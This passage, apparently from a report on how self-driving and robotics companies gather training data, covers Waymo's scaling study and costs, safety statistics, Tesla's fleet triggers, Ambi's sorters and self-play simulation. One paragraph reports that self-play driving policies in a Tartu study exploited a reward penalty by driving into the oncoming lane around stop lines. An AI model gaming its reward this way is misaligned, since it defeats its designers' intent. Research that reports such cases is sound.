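Self-driving companies also began by paying people for demonstrations. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, employs safety drivers in its test cars. When the software is driving, they watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. At other times they drive while the car records, and these manual trips are the demonstrations. Waymo still sends drivers ahead of its driverless cars. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that the company would start in Germany by mapping streets and testing cars with specialist drivers at the wheel.

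Driving is easier to record than most robot tasks. A teleoperator has to learn to work an arm from a distance, while a safety driver uses an ordinary steering wheel and pedals and can feel how the car responds. Nobody has to reset the scene between recordings either, because each junction brings a new situation. But the company has to pay safety drivers' full wages, whereas a seamstress who wears a head camera is already paid by someone else to sew.

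### What a driving log contains

A test car's sensors produce far more data than a planning model needs, so software first reduces the data to a description of the scene. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's models on such descriptions, which give the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights, and a map of the road as short line segments.

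The action in these logs is the path the car took, not the movements of the wheel and pedals. Suppose a safety driver slows down behind a cyclist, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, and passes. The model receives five seconds of the scene and predicts where the car went in the next 11. It also predicts the paths of seven other road users, since the cyclist's next move affects the driver's. It builds each path by choosing two small movements per second from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses words. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this coarseness limits compounding errors. That would fit the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors grow more slowly when actions are discrete.

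The descriptions leave out a lot, including all images, so the model can't detect that a pedestrian is looking at a phone or that another driver is waving the car through.

### From 2009 to driverless service

Google started the project in 2009, and it took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google begins testing with drivers at the wheel |
| 2016 | The project becomes a separate company, Waymo |
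| 2018 | Paid rides begin near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix |
| February 2023 | Waymo reports its first million miles without a driver or supervisor in the car |
| June 2024 | Service opens to everyone in San Francisco |
| June 2026 | Driverless miles reach 271.3 million |
| September 2026 | Service opens in Las Vegas |

Waymo's driverless mileage has grown very fast since 2023. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and its safety page lists 271.3 million through June. About 92 million of the June total were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The increase of about 50 million miles in three months fits the rate Waymo reported earlier in the year, over 4 million miles a week.

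Waymo now also needs less time to open a new city. In July 2026, Holt reported that the company would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (*Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). Three of the four were open to the public by early September, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Las Vegas opened to the public on 14 September (KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*), which makes 15, although Herger counts 16 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, 2026).

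Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but nearly half of the miles had no passenger on board (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service is therefore less efficient than it would seem from the number of rides.

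### The 447,000-hour scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of safety drivers driving manually, without help from the software. They sampled 59.8 million 30-second segments from nearly 6 million trips, using simple filters to remove faulty, dull and duplicate recordings. The result was 447,000 hours, or 51 years of continuous recording. The cars covered 5.6 million miles in that time, an average of 12.5 miles an hour, which is plausible for city traffic.

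The abstract gives the total as about 500,000 hours, which matches 59.8 million segments at the full 30 seconds each. The lower figure implies an average of 27 seconds per segment.

Each training example needs 16 seconds of driving, with five seconds of history and 11 to predict. The researchers slid a window of that length along each segment in steps of 1.5 seconds, which produced 541 million examples. Neighbouring examples share most of their content, so the set is much less varied than 541 million independent examples would be.

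The researchers then trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets. On a fixed budget, a larger model can process fewer examples, so for each budget they looked for the size that gave the lowest prediction error. Write C for computing power, N for the best model size and D for the best number of examples. Their fits were

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

Waymo's need for data grows more slowly than its computing power. With ten times as much computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples, although the exponents behind both figures have fairly wide margins of error. For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

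Driving models still need a lot of data for their size. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more of the budget for examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a model has to process many of them to learn anything unusual. Driving also probably requires less stored knowledge than language does, and more spatial reasoning. If the second reason matters most, the result may not apply to agents, because computer projects can require a lot of knowledge.

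Prediction error fell as computing power, model size and data grew together, but the curve began to flatten. A formula with a constant fitted much better than one without:

L(C) = a / C^b + L_∞

L_∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, and a and b are fitted constants. Part of that error may be impossible to remove, since nobody can know whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. The researchers think the limited dataset, the overlapping examples and the sparse scene descriptions are more likely causes.

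### Tests in simulated traffic

To test whether models that predict better also drive better, the team fine-tuned each model to drive one car along a set route in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, and trained models controlled the rest. Ten times a second, the driving model generated 128 possible futures. The software chose one close to the average of the others, with a bonus for progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had.

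As pretraining grew, failures fell along a curve similar to the one for prediction error. In the robot studies by Allshire and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, measures of prediction error were a poor guide to success. Baniodeh and colleagues note that earlier driving studies compared models with different designs, whereas their own study changed only the scale. Their definition of failure may also have made the two curves more alike, because two of its three conditions measure how closely the car matched a human driver's progress, which is similar to what the models learned to predict.

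The team also tested whether a model can learn to drive from other road users. They trained models on the same logs without the Waymo safety driver's path, then tested how well the models predicted that path. Ten miles of these logs were as useful for training as two to three miles with the path included. Waymo pays no wages for other people's driving, so this is a promising source of by-product data. But Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so the other drivers were on the same streets at the same time as the safety drivers. Video from another company's vans might be less useful.

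### What the logs cost

Baniodeh and colleagues give no costs, so the estimate here depends on assumptions. The wages are the same as for the American teleoperation site.

| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, per hour | $36 | Assumed, as for teleoperation |
| Supervision, per hour | $6 | Assumed, as for teleoperation |
| Car and sensors, per hour | $20 | Assumed $200,000 over five years of 2,000 hours |
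| Energy, insurance and repairs, per hour | $10 | Assumed |
| **Total per paid hour** | **$72** | |
| Processing, per usable hour | $10 | Assumed, mostly automatic |

Drivers take breaks, charge the car and travel to the places where they record, and the filters discard some of what remains. If half of the paid hours are usable, a usable hour costs

$72 / 0.5 + $10 = $154

and 447,000 hours cost about $69 million. Other fractions give these totals:

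| Usable fraction | Cost per usable hour | Cost of 447,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $82 | $37 million |
| 50% | $154 | $69 million |
| 25% | $298 | $133 million |
| 10% | $730 | $326 million |

If 25% of the recorded driving is usable, each usable hour costs only slightly more than the $264 estimated for teleoperation at the same wages. A car is much more expensive than a pair of small robot arms, but people don't have to label each driving segment by hand.

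Waymo's announced funding rounds total about $27 billion: $3.2 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. The middle estimate of $69 million is about 0.25% of that total, and the highest estimate is 1.2%. The true share is smaller because the total excludes what Google and Alphabet spent before 2020.

The study's dataset is only a sample of Waymo's recordings. Ten times as many hours at $154 an hour would have cost about $690 million, or 2.5% of the funding. But safety drivers were also mapping streets and testing software, so Waymo would have had to pay part of their wages even if it had recorded nothing.

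If half the recorded time is usable, about 450 drivers could have recorded 447,000 usable hours in one year, and 100 drivers could have done it in less than five. Neither the price nor the speed of recording therefore explains why the public had to wait until 2020.

### Diminishing returns from more driving

Some researchers train end-to-end models, which plan a path from camera images without first producing a separate description of the scene. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at NVIDIA on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The largest was over six times the size of nuPlan, a public dataset of 1,282 hours. The model predicted the car's path for the next three seconds, and the researchers measured how far the predicted final position was from the car's actual position.

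They fitted a curve of the same form as the scaling law in the first section. Its constant term is about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so even unlimited data of the same kind could reduce that error by only about 7%. The last column shows their estimates in dollars, at $154 an hour.

| Further reduction in error | Extra hours needed | Cost at $154 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | $0.6 million |
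| 3% | 29,000 | $4.5 million |
| 5% | 273,000 | $42 million |

These numbers may be too low. When fitted to only the smaller datasets, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

Naumann and colleagues replaced the part of the model that processes images with one about twice the size. The new model matched the old one's best result with less data, around 3,000 hours of recordings. A developer whose results stop improving therefore has reason to try a larger model before paying for more recordings.

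Better prediction did not lead to better driving in their simulator. On two quiet stretches of motorway, the cars went about a kilometre on average before leaving the road. This distance stopped increasing once the training data reached 256 hours. The researchers partly blame compounding error. Simulated images also look different from real ones, but altering the training images to allow for this did not help.

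Differences between the tests could explain the apparent contradiction with Waymo's result. Waymo's models received a description of the scene, so they did not have to process unfamiliar images. Their runs also lasted only 30 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, so many of NVIDIA's failures would have happened after a run that short had ended.

A model can learn more from the same recording if it has to predict more of what the recording contains. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveVLA-W0* that a car's path consists of only a few numbers, which gives a large model little to learn from. They also trained their model to predict what the camera would show next. On a set of 70 million frames from over a million clips, additional data helped this model more than it helped one trained only on actions. Developers of agents could try the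 same approach with project records by having a model predict a colleague's reply or a program's output as well as the worker's next action.

### Choosing which driving to use

Naumann and colleagues' data show why ordinary driving becomes repetitive. Keeping to a lane makes up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a method called MOSAIC for choosing more useful clips. It sorts the available recordings into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each group. Short training runs then show how much the model gains from each group, and MOSAIC fits a curve to the results:

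gain = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips from the group, a is the most the group can contribute, and τ sets how slowly the benefit of adding more of its clips shrinks. MOSAIC picks each clip from whichever group has the largest predicted gain at that point.

The researchers scored the resulting models on nine measures, including collisions and staying on the road. One experiment used a pool of about 31,500 ten-second clips from four cities. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, Pittsburgh became more useful as the dataset grew, and Las Vegas added the least. Models trained on clips chosen by MOSAIC matched the score of models trained on randomly chosen clips, with over 80% fewer clips. With a smaller set that already concentrated on difficult driving, MOSAIC needed 42% fewer clips to match a model trained on everything.

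A poor selection method can do worse than random selection. The model scored 73.5 with the 4,000 clips it was least certain about, compared with 80.4 with random clips and 84.3 with clips chosen by MOSAIC.

These savings are in training rather than drivers' wages, because all the clips had already been recorded. To save on recording, a company would have to use the curves to decide where to send its drivers next. The experiments were also small, since 4,000 ten-second clips are only about 11 hours of driving. Still, a developer could buy project records the same way, starting with a few from each profession, training on them, and ordering more where the gain is largest.

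### Rare events

No selection method can find an event that nobody recorded. In the cities where Waymo operates, the company's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. At that rate, the study's 5.6 million miles would contain

5.6 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2

such crashes, and careful professional drivers probably had fewer. The benchmark for crashes with any injury is 3.77 per million miles, or about 21 in the whole dataset. Near misses are more common and probably more useful, because they show how a driver avoided the crash. Even so, they are a tiny part of 447,000 hours.

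A model can score well on average and still be dangerous. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation policies on growing numbers of nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Performance levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. The researchers then used simple classifiers to extract predictions of nearby vehicles' movements from a model's internal state. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions they still detected the dangerous car too late.

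The models had also learned bad habits. They drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. When the researchers corrected a model's prediction of another vehicle's path, the model's own plan often became safer. The models could apparently avoid a hazard but had been trained on too few to recognise one in time.

Companies can get more rare events by staging them on a test track, creating them in simulation, or recording many more miles, as Tesla does with its customers' cars. Baniodeh and colleagues describe an earlier study, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which a larger share of rare situations improved performance considerably. Long projects also have rare events, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through, and a developer who buys a few hundred project records may get none of them.

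### 275 million miles without a failure

Waymo also had to show that its cars were safe, which takes much more driving than training does. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If failures happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, this chance must be at most 5%:

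e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that distance, assuming no deaths. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles.

The study's 5.6 million miles of demonstrations are 2% of 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars passed 275 million miles in July 2026, nearly six years after the Phoenix service opened, but they did not meet the condition of no deaths if every fatal crash counts regardless of fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

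Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. At the human benchmark for serious injuries, the same formula requires about 14 million miles without a failure. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent.

These comparisons are limited because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the human benchmark excludes motorways (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the older miles come from earlier versions. But the difference between three crashes and 58 is too large to be explained by chance.

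This evidence comes from driverless miles, so Waymo could not have had it before it opened its service. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. The company also cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoids collisions. It expanded gradually as the record grew, which is partly why the first million miles took until 2023.

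The same calculation will apply to agents on a smaller scale. To show with 95% confidence that an agent ruins no more than 1% of month-long projects, developers would need about 300 projects in a row without a failure. Many copies of the agent could work at once, but someone would still have to check 300 months of work.

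## Data from products in use: Tesla's cars and Ambi's sorting robots

Unlike Waymo, which pays its safety drivers, Tesla can collect driving data from paying customers. Its cars have seven or eight cameras and a computer that can run its driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Tesla can record trips both when the software drives and when the owner does. These recordings are by-product data, because the owner would have made the trip anyway.

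### How a recording gets from a car into training

Tesla's cars produce far more video than the company can keep. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the head of its AI team, Elluswamy (2025), put the amount at 500 years of driving, which the news site Teslarati reported as the fleet's daily output. That is 4.4 million hours, about ten times the amount in Waymo's whole scaling study. The figure is plausible because it equals about half an hour a day for each of the 8.5 million cars Tesla had delivered by then.

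Engineers choose what to keep by installing triggers, small programs that save a clip when a particular condition occurs. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team spent four months developing more than 200 of them. Some saved a clip when the results from two cameras, or from a camera and the radar, did not match. Others saved clips of situations likely to be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. Elluswamy says Tesla also uses small neural networks to find specific situations.

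Tesla can also compare the software's choices with the driver's by installing a new version of the network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions but can't control the car. Engineers then check its output against the older network, the radar and what the driver did. Suppose the new network predicts a steady 40 miles an hour and the driver brakes hard. The network may have missed a child at the kerb, or the driver may have missed a turning. Either way, the mismatch identifies a few seconds worth checking among hours of uneventful driving. The network runs whether or not the car's driver assistance is on, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019).

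Once engineers know what data is missing, they can have the cars collect more of it. In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues (2021) described a truck that dropped snow in front of a Tesla. The snow hid the car ahead, and the network lost track of that car because its training data had few such scenes. The engineers set the fleet to collect similar clips, and software labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which would have taken people several months. The team did the same for about 200 conditions.

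Unlike the software in the car, the labelling software can use frames recorded after the moment it is labelling. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out three seconds later, it can use the later frames to work out where the pedestrian was while hidden. It can also combine clips from different cars that drove through the same junction.

The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes the full cycle. Engineers run a network in shadow mode, study its predictions, adjust the triggers, turn the network's mistakes into tests, add similar clips to the training data, and retrain. Tesla went through this cycle seven times for one release in 2021 and ended with a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects.

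Tesla now trains a network that takes in camera video and produces steering and acceleration directly, so drivers' actions matter more as examples. Elluswamy shows a car moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers would struggle to write a rule for when that is sensible, but drivers routinely make that judgment.

Because good predictions of recorded driving don't guarantee good driving, Elluswamy's team also tests its networks on a balanced set of scenes and replays old failures to see whether a new network would avoid them.

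### Miles driven and hours trained on

FSD passed 10 billion miles in early May 2026, when the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the January rate (新浪汽车, *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑*, 2026). By July the rate was about 38 million miles a day, or 13.7 billion a year, according to a Tesla investor cited in Jin's *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* (2026). At those rates, the total would have reached 16 to 18 billion miles by early December.

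This measures how much people use the product, not how much Tesla learns from it. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* explains that owners must opt in to sharing clips for training, that a clip may be several megabytes, and that cars collect clips only in limited scenarios. The 2021 dataset of a million clips contained about 2,800 hours of driving, an amount the 2025 fleet would have driven in less than a minute. Tesla surely trains on much more now, but still on a very small share of its customers' driving.

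The mileage is most valuable for finding rare events. Tesla says that cars with FSD on have a major collision once every 5.3 million miles. At 29 million miles a day, that would be five or six a day, and many more near misses. The recordings in Waymo's study would be expected to contain about one serious crash. Even so, Karpathy and colleagues had to simulate some scenes that the fleet was unlikely to record, such as a couple and their dog running along a motorway.

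### What customers and Tesla each pay for

Customers pay for the car, the electricity, the insurance and the subscription, and they do the driving themselves. At the $72 an hour estimated for a Waymo safety driver and car, and an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 10 billion miles would cost

(10,000,000,000 / 30) × $72 = $24 billion

which is nearly as much as all of Waymo's announced funding. Tesla has to put cameras and a computer in every car, but it needs both to sell FSD, and customers cover their cost in the price.

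Tesla's own spending on data begins after its cars have recorded it. In 2021 the company employed more than 1,000 people to label the data. At the $36 an hour assumed for American operators, these labelers would cost about $72 million a year, slightly more than the middle estimate for the cost of all the recordings in Waymo's study. Tesla still recruits people to label video from its cars.

Storage is also expensive. The 2021 dataset took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 540 gigabytes per hour of driving, partly because the clips had 36 frames a second, as NVIDIA notes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing an hour of driving for a year would cost about $130, not much less than the $154 estimated for a usable hour from a hired driver. Storing one day of the whole fleet's driving in that form would cost $47 million a month. Compression would reduce these costs greatly, but the company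 would still have to discard nearly all of its by-product data to keep it cheap.

Tesla saves on drivers' wages, but it still needs a great deal of money to train on what they record. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.76 billion on research and development, 69% more than a year earlier, and $4.73 billion on capital investment. Both totals include robots and other projects. The company planned to have 400 megawatts of computing power for training by the end of the year, according to *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%* (李, 2026).

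### Tesla and Waymo at the end of 2026

The Tesla fleet has recorded far more driving than Waymo's, but Waymo has far more experience of driving without anyone at the wheel.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a customer supervising | 10 billion by May, perhaps 16 to 18 billion by December | None |
| Driverless miles | Nearly 2 million by the end of September | 271.3 million by the end of June |
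| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses |
| Detailed maps made in advance | No | Yes |
| Driverless service | Seven cities | 15 or 16 metropolitan areas |

Tesla's driverless service is growing quickly from a small base. In July, the company reported 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and by 3 September it had reported a million (Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Fort Worth became the seventh city with the service on 2 November, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Tesla still had safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in the middle of the year.

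On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* points out that this figure may include supervised trips, but driverless trips alone may account for it. The driverless total roughly doubled in the four weeks to the end of September, and at that pace it would have reached 10 million miles at the start of December.

Waymo's and Tesla's safety records are hard to compare. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had 58. Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles between major collisions is for the software and an attentive driver together, so it doesn't measure the safety of the software alone. Tesla compares it with 660,000 miles for the average American driver, but 新浪汽车 reports that experts consider the comparison misleading because Tesla counts crashes differently from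 the federal road-safety agency.

Results from the robotaxis are more relevant, but there are few so far. The Austin fleet had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026, around four times the average rate for human drivers. An employee must have been in the car for more than half of those miles, because Tesla's total driverless mileage was still only 380,000 in July. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet finally seemed to be running without supervision.

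Tesla said that its first 380,000 driverless miles included "zero notable incidents". That is weak evidence, whatever counts as notable. At the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo uses for human drivers, the expected number over that distance is 1.4, and the chance of having none is

e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.24

An average human driver would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of matching this record. At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would have 38 injury crashes over 10 million miles, so a detailed account of Tesla's crashes since July would be much more informative.

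### Does the larger fleet win?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the company needs about 10 billion miles of real driving to make unsupervised driving safe. But mileage does not appear to be what matters most. By the middle of 2026, Tesla's FSD had driven roughly 40 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars, yet Waymo had about 700 times as many driverless miles as Tesla.

According to Kothari, Waymo's cars took ten years to drive their first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo therefore had roughly 20 million miles when it opened its service to the public in 2020, about 1/500 of Musk's threshold.

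Tesla has also been slower than it expected. In October 2025, when customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD, Musk forecast that Tesla would operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, with no safety drivers in large parts of Austin (Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*). In July 2026, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* listed seven areas, including the Bay Area.

Tesla replies that its approach will spread faster once it works. Elluswamy argues that a camera-only network works across different vehicles, places and weather, and he wants to make the whole customer fleet fully autonomous. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, so even a small fraction of them would be a far larger robotaxi fleet than anyone has today. Its robotaxi service reached 10 million miles in less than 18 months, but Waymo drove its early miles when the technology was much less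 developed, and Tesla could build on the progress since then.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo can't isolate the effect of data, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo started in 2009, and its cars have more kinds of sensor and maps of the streets they use. Tesla has tried to build software that works almost anywhere, which is harder than covering one city at a time. Its network must also run on the computers already in customers' cars, and owners of older models get a reduced version. Regulation matters too, and Kothari notes that most Tesla robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

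The history rules out the simplest form of the claim, that the company with the most miles will be the first to remove the driver. It doesn't show whether a larger fleet helps when companies have the same sensors and maps, or whether Tesla will overtake Waymo later. The advantage of a large fleet could also be smaller than its mileage implies. Dimlioglu and colleagues consider it inefficient to train on all the data a company has collected, which can run to hundreds of millions of hours, so a fleet only has to be large enough to supply the clips engineers want.

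### Ambi's package sorters

Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, collects data from working robots in a similar way. Its 22 years of data come from over 100 million packages that its machines sorted for postal services and warehouses in the four years to August 2025. That is about 193,000 hours, or seven seconds per package, and is equivalent to five or six robots working nonstop for those four years. Ambi's customers paid for the sorting that produced the data, whereas the same number of hours of paid teleoperation would cost $10 million to $51 million at the estimated rates.

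Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help. At seven seconds per package, a robot handles about 500 an hour, so it drops fewer than one in a hundred. A warehouse can tolerate this because someone can usually pick the package up.

Goldberg says such data also help robots learn related skills, and gives the example of Ambi's robots stacking packages. Stacking is very different from sorting, because the robot has to decide where each box should go and keep the pile stable. He gives no success rates for stacking with and without the sorting data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The sorting data probably help somewhat, since Google's robot got better at picking objects from a bin when its training included another robot's grasping data.

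### Useful before fully capable

Ambi and Tesla could collect this data only because customers wanted their products before the software could do everything. When Karpathy joined Tesla, about four years before the 2021 presentation, its cars could do little more than stay in a motorway lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. People still bought them, because a Tesla is a useful car even if its owner does all the driving. Ambi chose a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change. Its engineers also combined learned models with older methods, such as calculating the joint angles that put a gripper in the right place, so the robots could start work before Ambi had enough data to learn everything.

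Tesla and Ambi both have someone available to handle mistakes at an acceptable cost. A warehouse worker can pick up a dropped package, and a Tesla owner can take the wheel without charging Tesla for the time. A robotaxi with nobody in it lacks this protection, so Waymo had to pay drivers until its software was good enough to do without them.

Once a product is useful, improving it and collecting data from it can reinforce each other, which Goldberg calls a data flywheel. The share of new Teslas in North America that came with an FSD subscription rose from over 55% in the second quarter of 2026 to over 75% in the third. With more subscribers, engineers can see the software make mistakes in more situations.

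### What customers keep for themselves

This data leaves out tasks that customers don't already trust the product to do. Drivers may use FSD on a quiet motorway but turn it off in a crowded car park. They also tend to take over when something seems about to go wrong, so the recording doesn't show whether the software would have recovered. Logs from AI agents could similarly lack month-long projects if users keep those for themselves.

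This selection can also make a product look better than it is. In an invented example, half of all miles are on motorways, crashes are three times as common per mile in cities, and drivers use the software for 90% of their motorway miles but only 20% of their city miles. Motorways would make up 82% of the software's miles, so it would have 32% fewer crashes per mile than average even if it were no safer than a human on either kind of road. That is too small to explain the eightfold difference Tesla reports, but newer cars, drivers' takeovers and different definitions of a crash could account for some of the rest.

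Tesla can partly fill the gap in its training data because its cars can also save clips when the owner is driving. The rare scenes Elluswamy showed in his talk came from manual driving. Ambi has no equivalent because its machines record only packages, and 22 years of sorting contains no examples of folding a shirt or washing a cup.

A company has to go back to commissioning data for tasks that no customer would yet give to its product. Tesla is doing this with Optimus, its humanoid robot. The first robots from the production line in California will go to an "Optimus Academy", where Tesla will use them to collect training data.

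## Simulated practice in place of recorded behaviour

A developer who can't get recordings from customers can pay people to make them, or can sometimes train a policy in a simulator instead, where an hour of experience costs almost nothing and a crash does no damage. Driving policies have learned this way with little or no human driving to copy, and software can now generate demonstrations for some simple robot tasks.

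### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, one policy controls every road user in a simulated town and learns from what happens to all of them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW for this purpose. It starts from eight artificial road maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, and randomly stretches, skews and mirrors them. It places up to 150 road users on a map and gives each one a destination.

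At each step, the policy receives a description of one road user's surroundings, including the road edges, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations. The policy chooses an action, then the simulator moves everyone and calculates a reward. The reward goes up when the road user reaches a goal and down when it collides, runs a red light or brakes too sharply.

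The weight of each part of the reward varies between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives the weights only for the road user it is controlling, so it has to handle other drivers without advance information about their habits.

After a batch of driving, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward that a second network had predicted:

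advantage = reward that followed the action − reward predicted beforehand

The program makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It discards up to 80% of the steps because their advantage is close to zero. Most of the discarded steps show ordinary driving, such as going straight between junctions, which also makes up most of Waymo's logs.

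Because all the road users share one policy, the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. In one test, cars in several motorway lanes had to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. They did not all merge reliably until after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

One computer with eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving per hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run costs less than $8,000. Hiring drivers for the same 9,500 years, or about 83 million hours, would cost about $6 billion at the $72 an hour estimated for Waymo.

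### Safe driving without the rules of the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on recordings from any of them. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on real traffic. The policy beat the best specialised system on each benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

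In a longer test in GIGAFLOW itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with other people. In the simulated test, all the other drivers were copies of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce these results as a step towards a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained their policies on a map of the city's streets. On three sets of CARLA routes, these policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW's. They were a tenth of the size, had much less practice, and had never driven on CARLA's roads, whereas GIGAFLOW trained on altered versions of CARLA maps.

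Some of the failures came from the reward, which penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red. Each line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation.

The Tartu reward also had no penalty for ignoring a give-way line. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with such a line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. The policy had learned to avoid crashes but not who should go first. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way properly, so they suggest combining self-play with human driving data.

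### Thirty minutes of human driving

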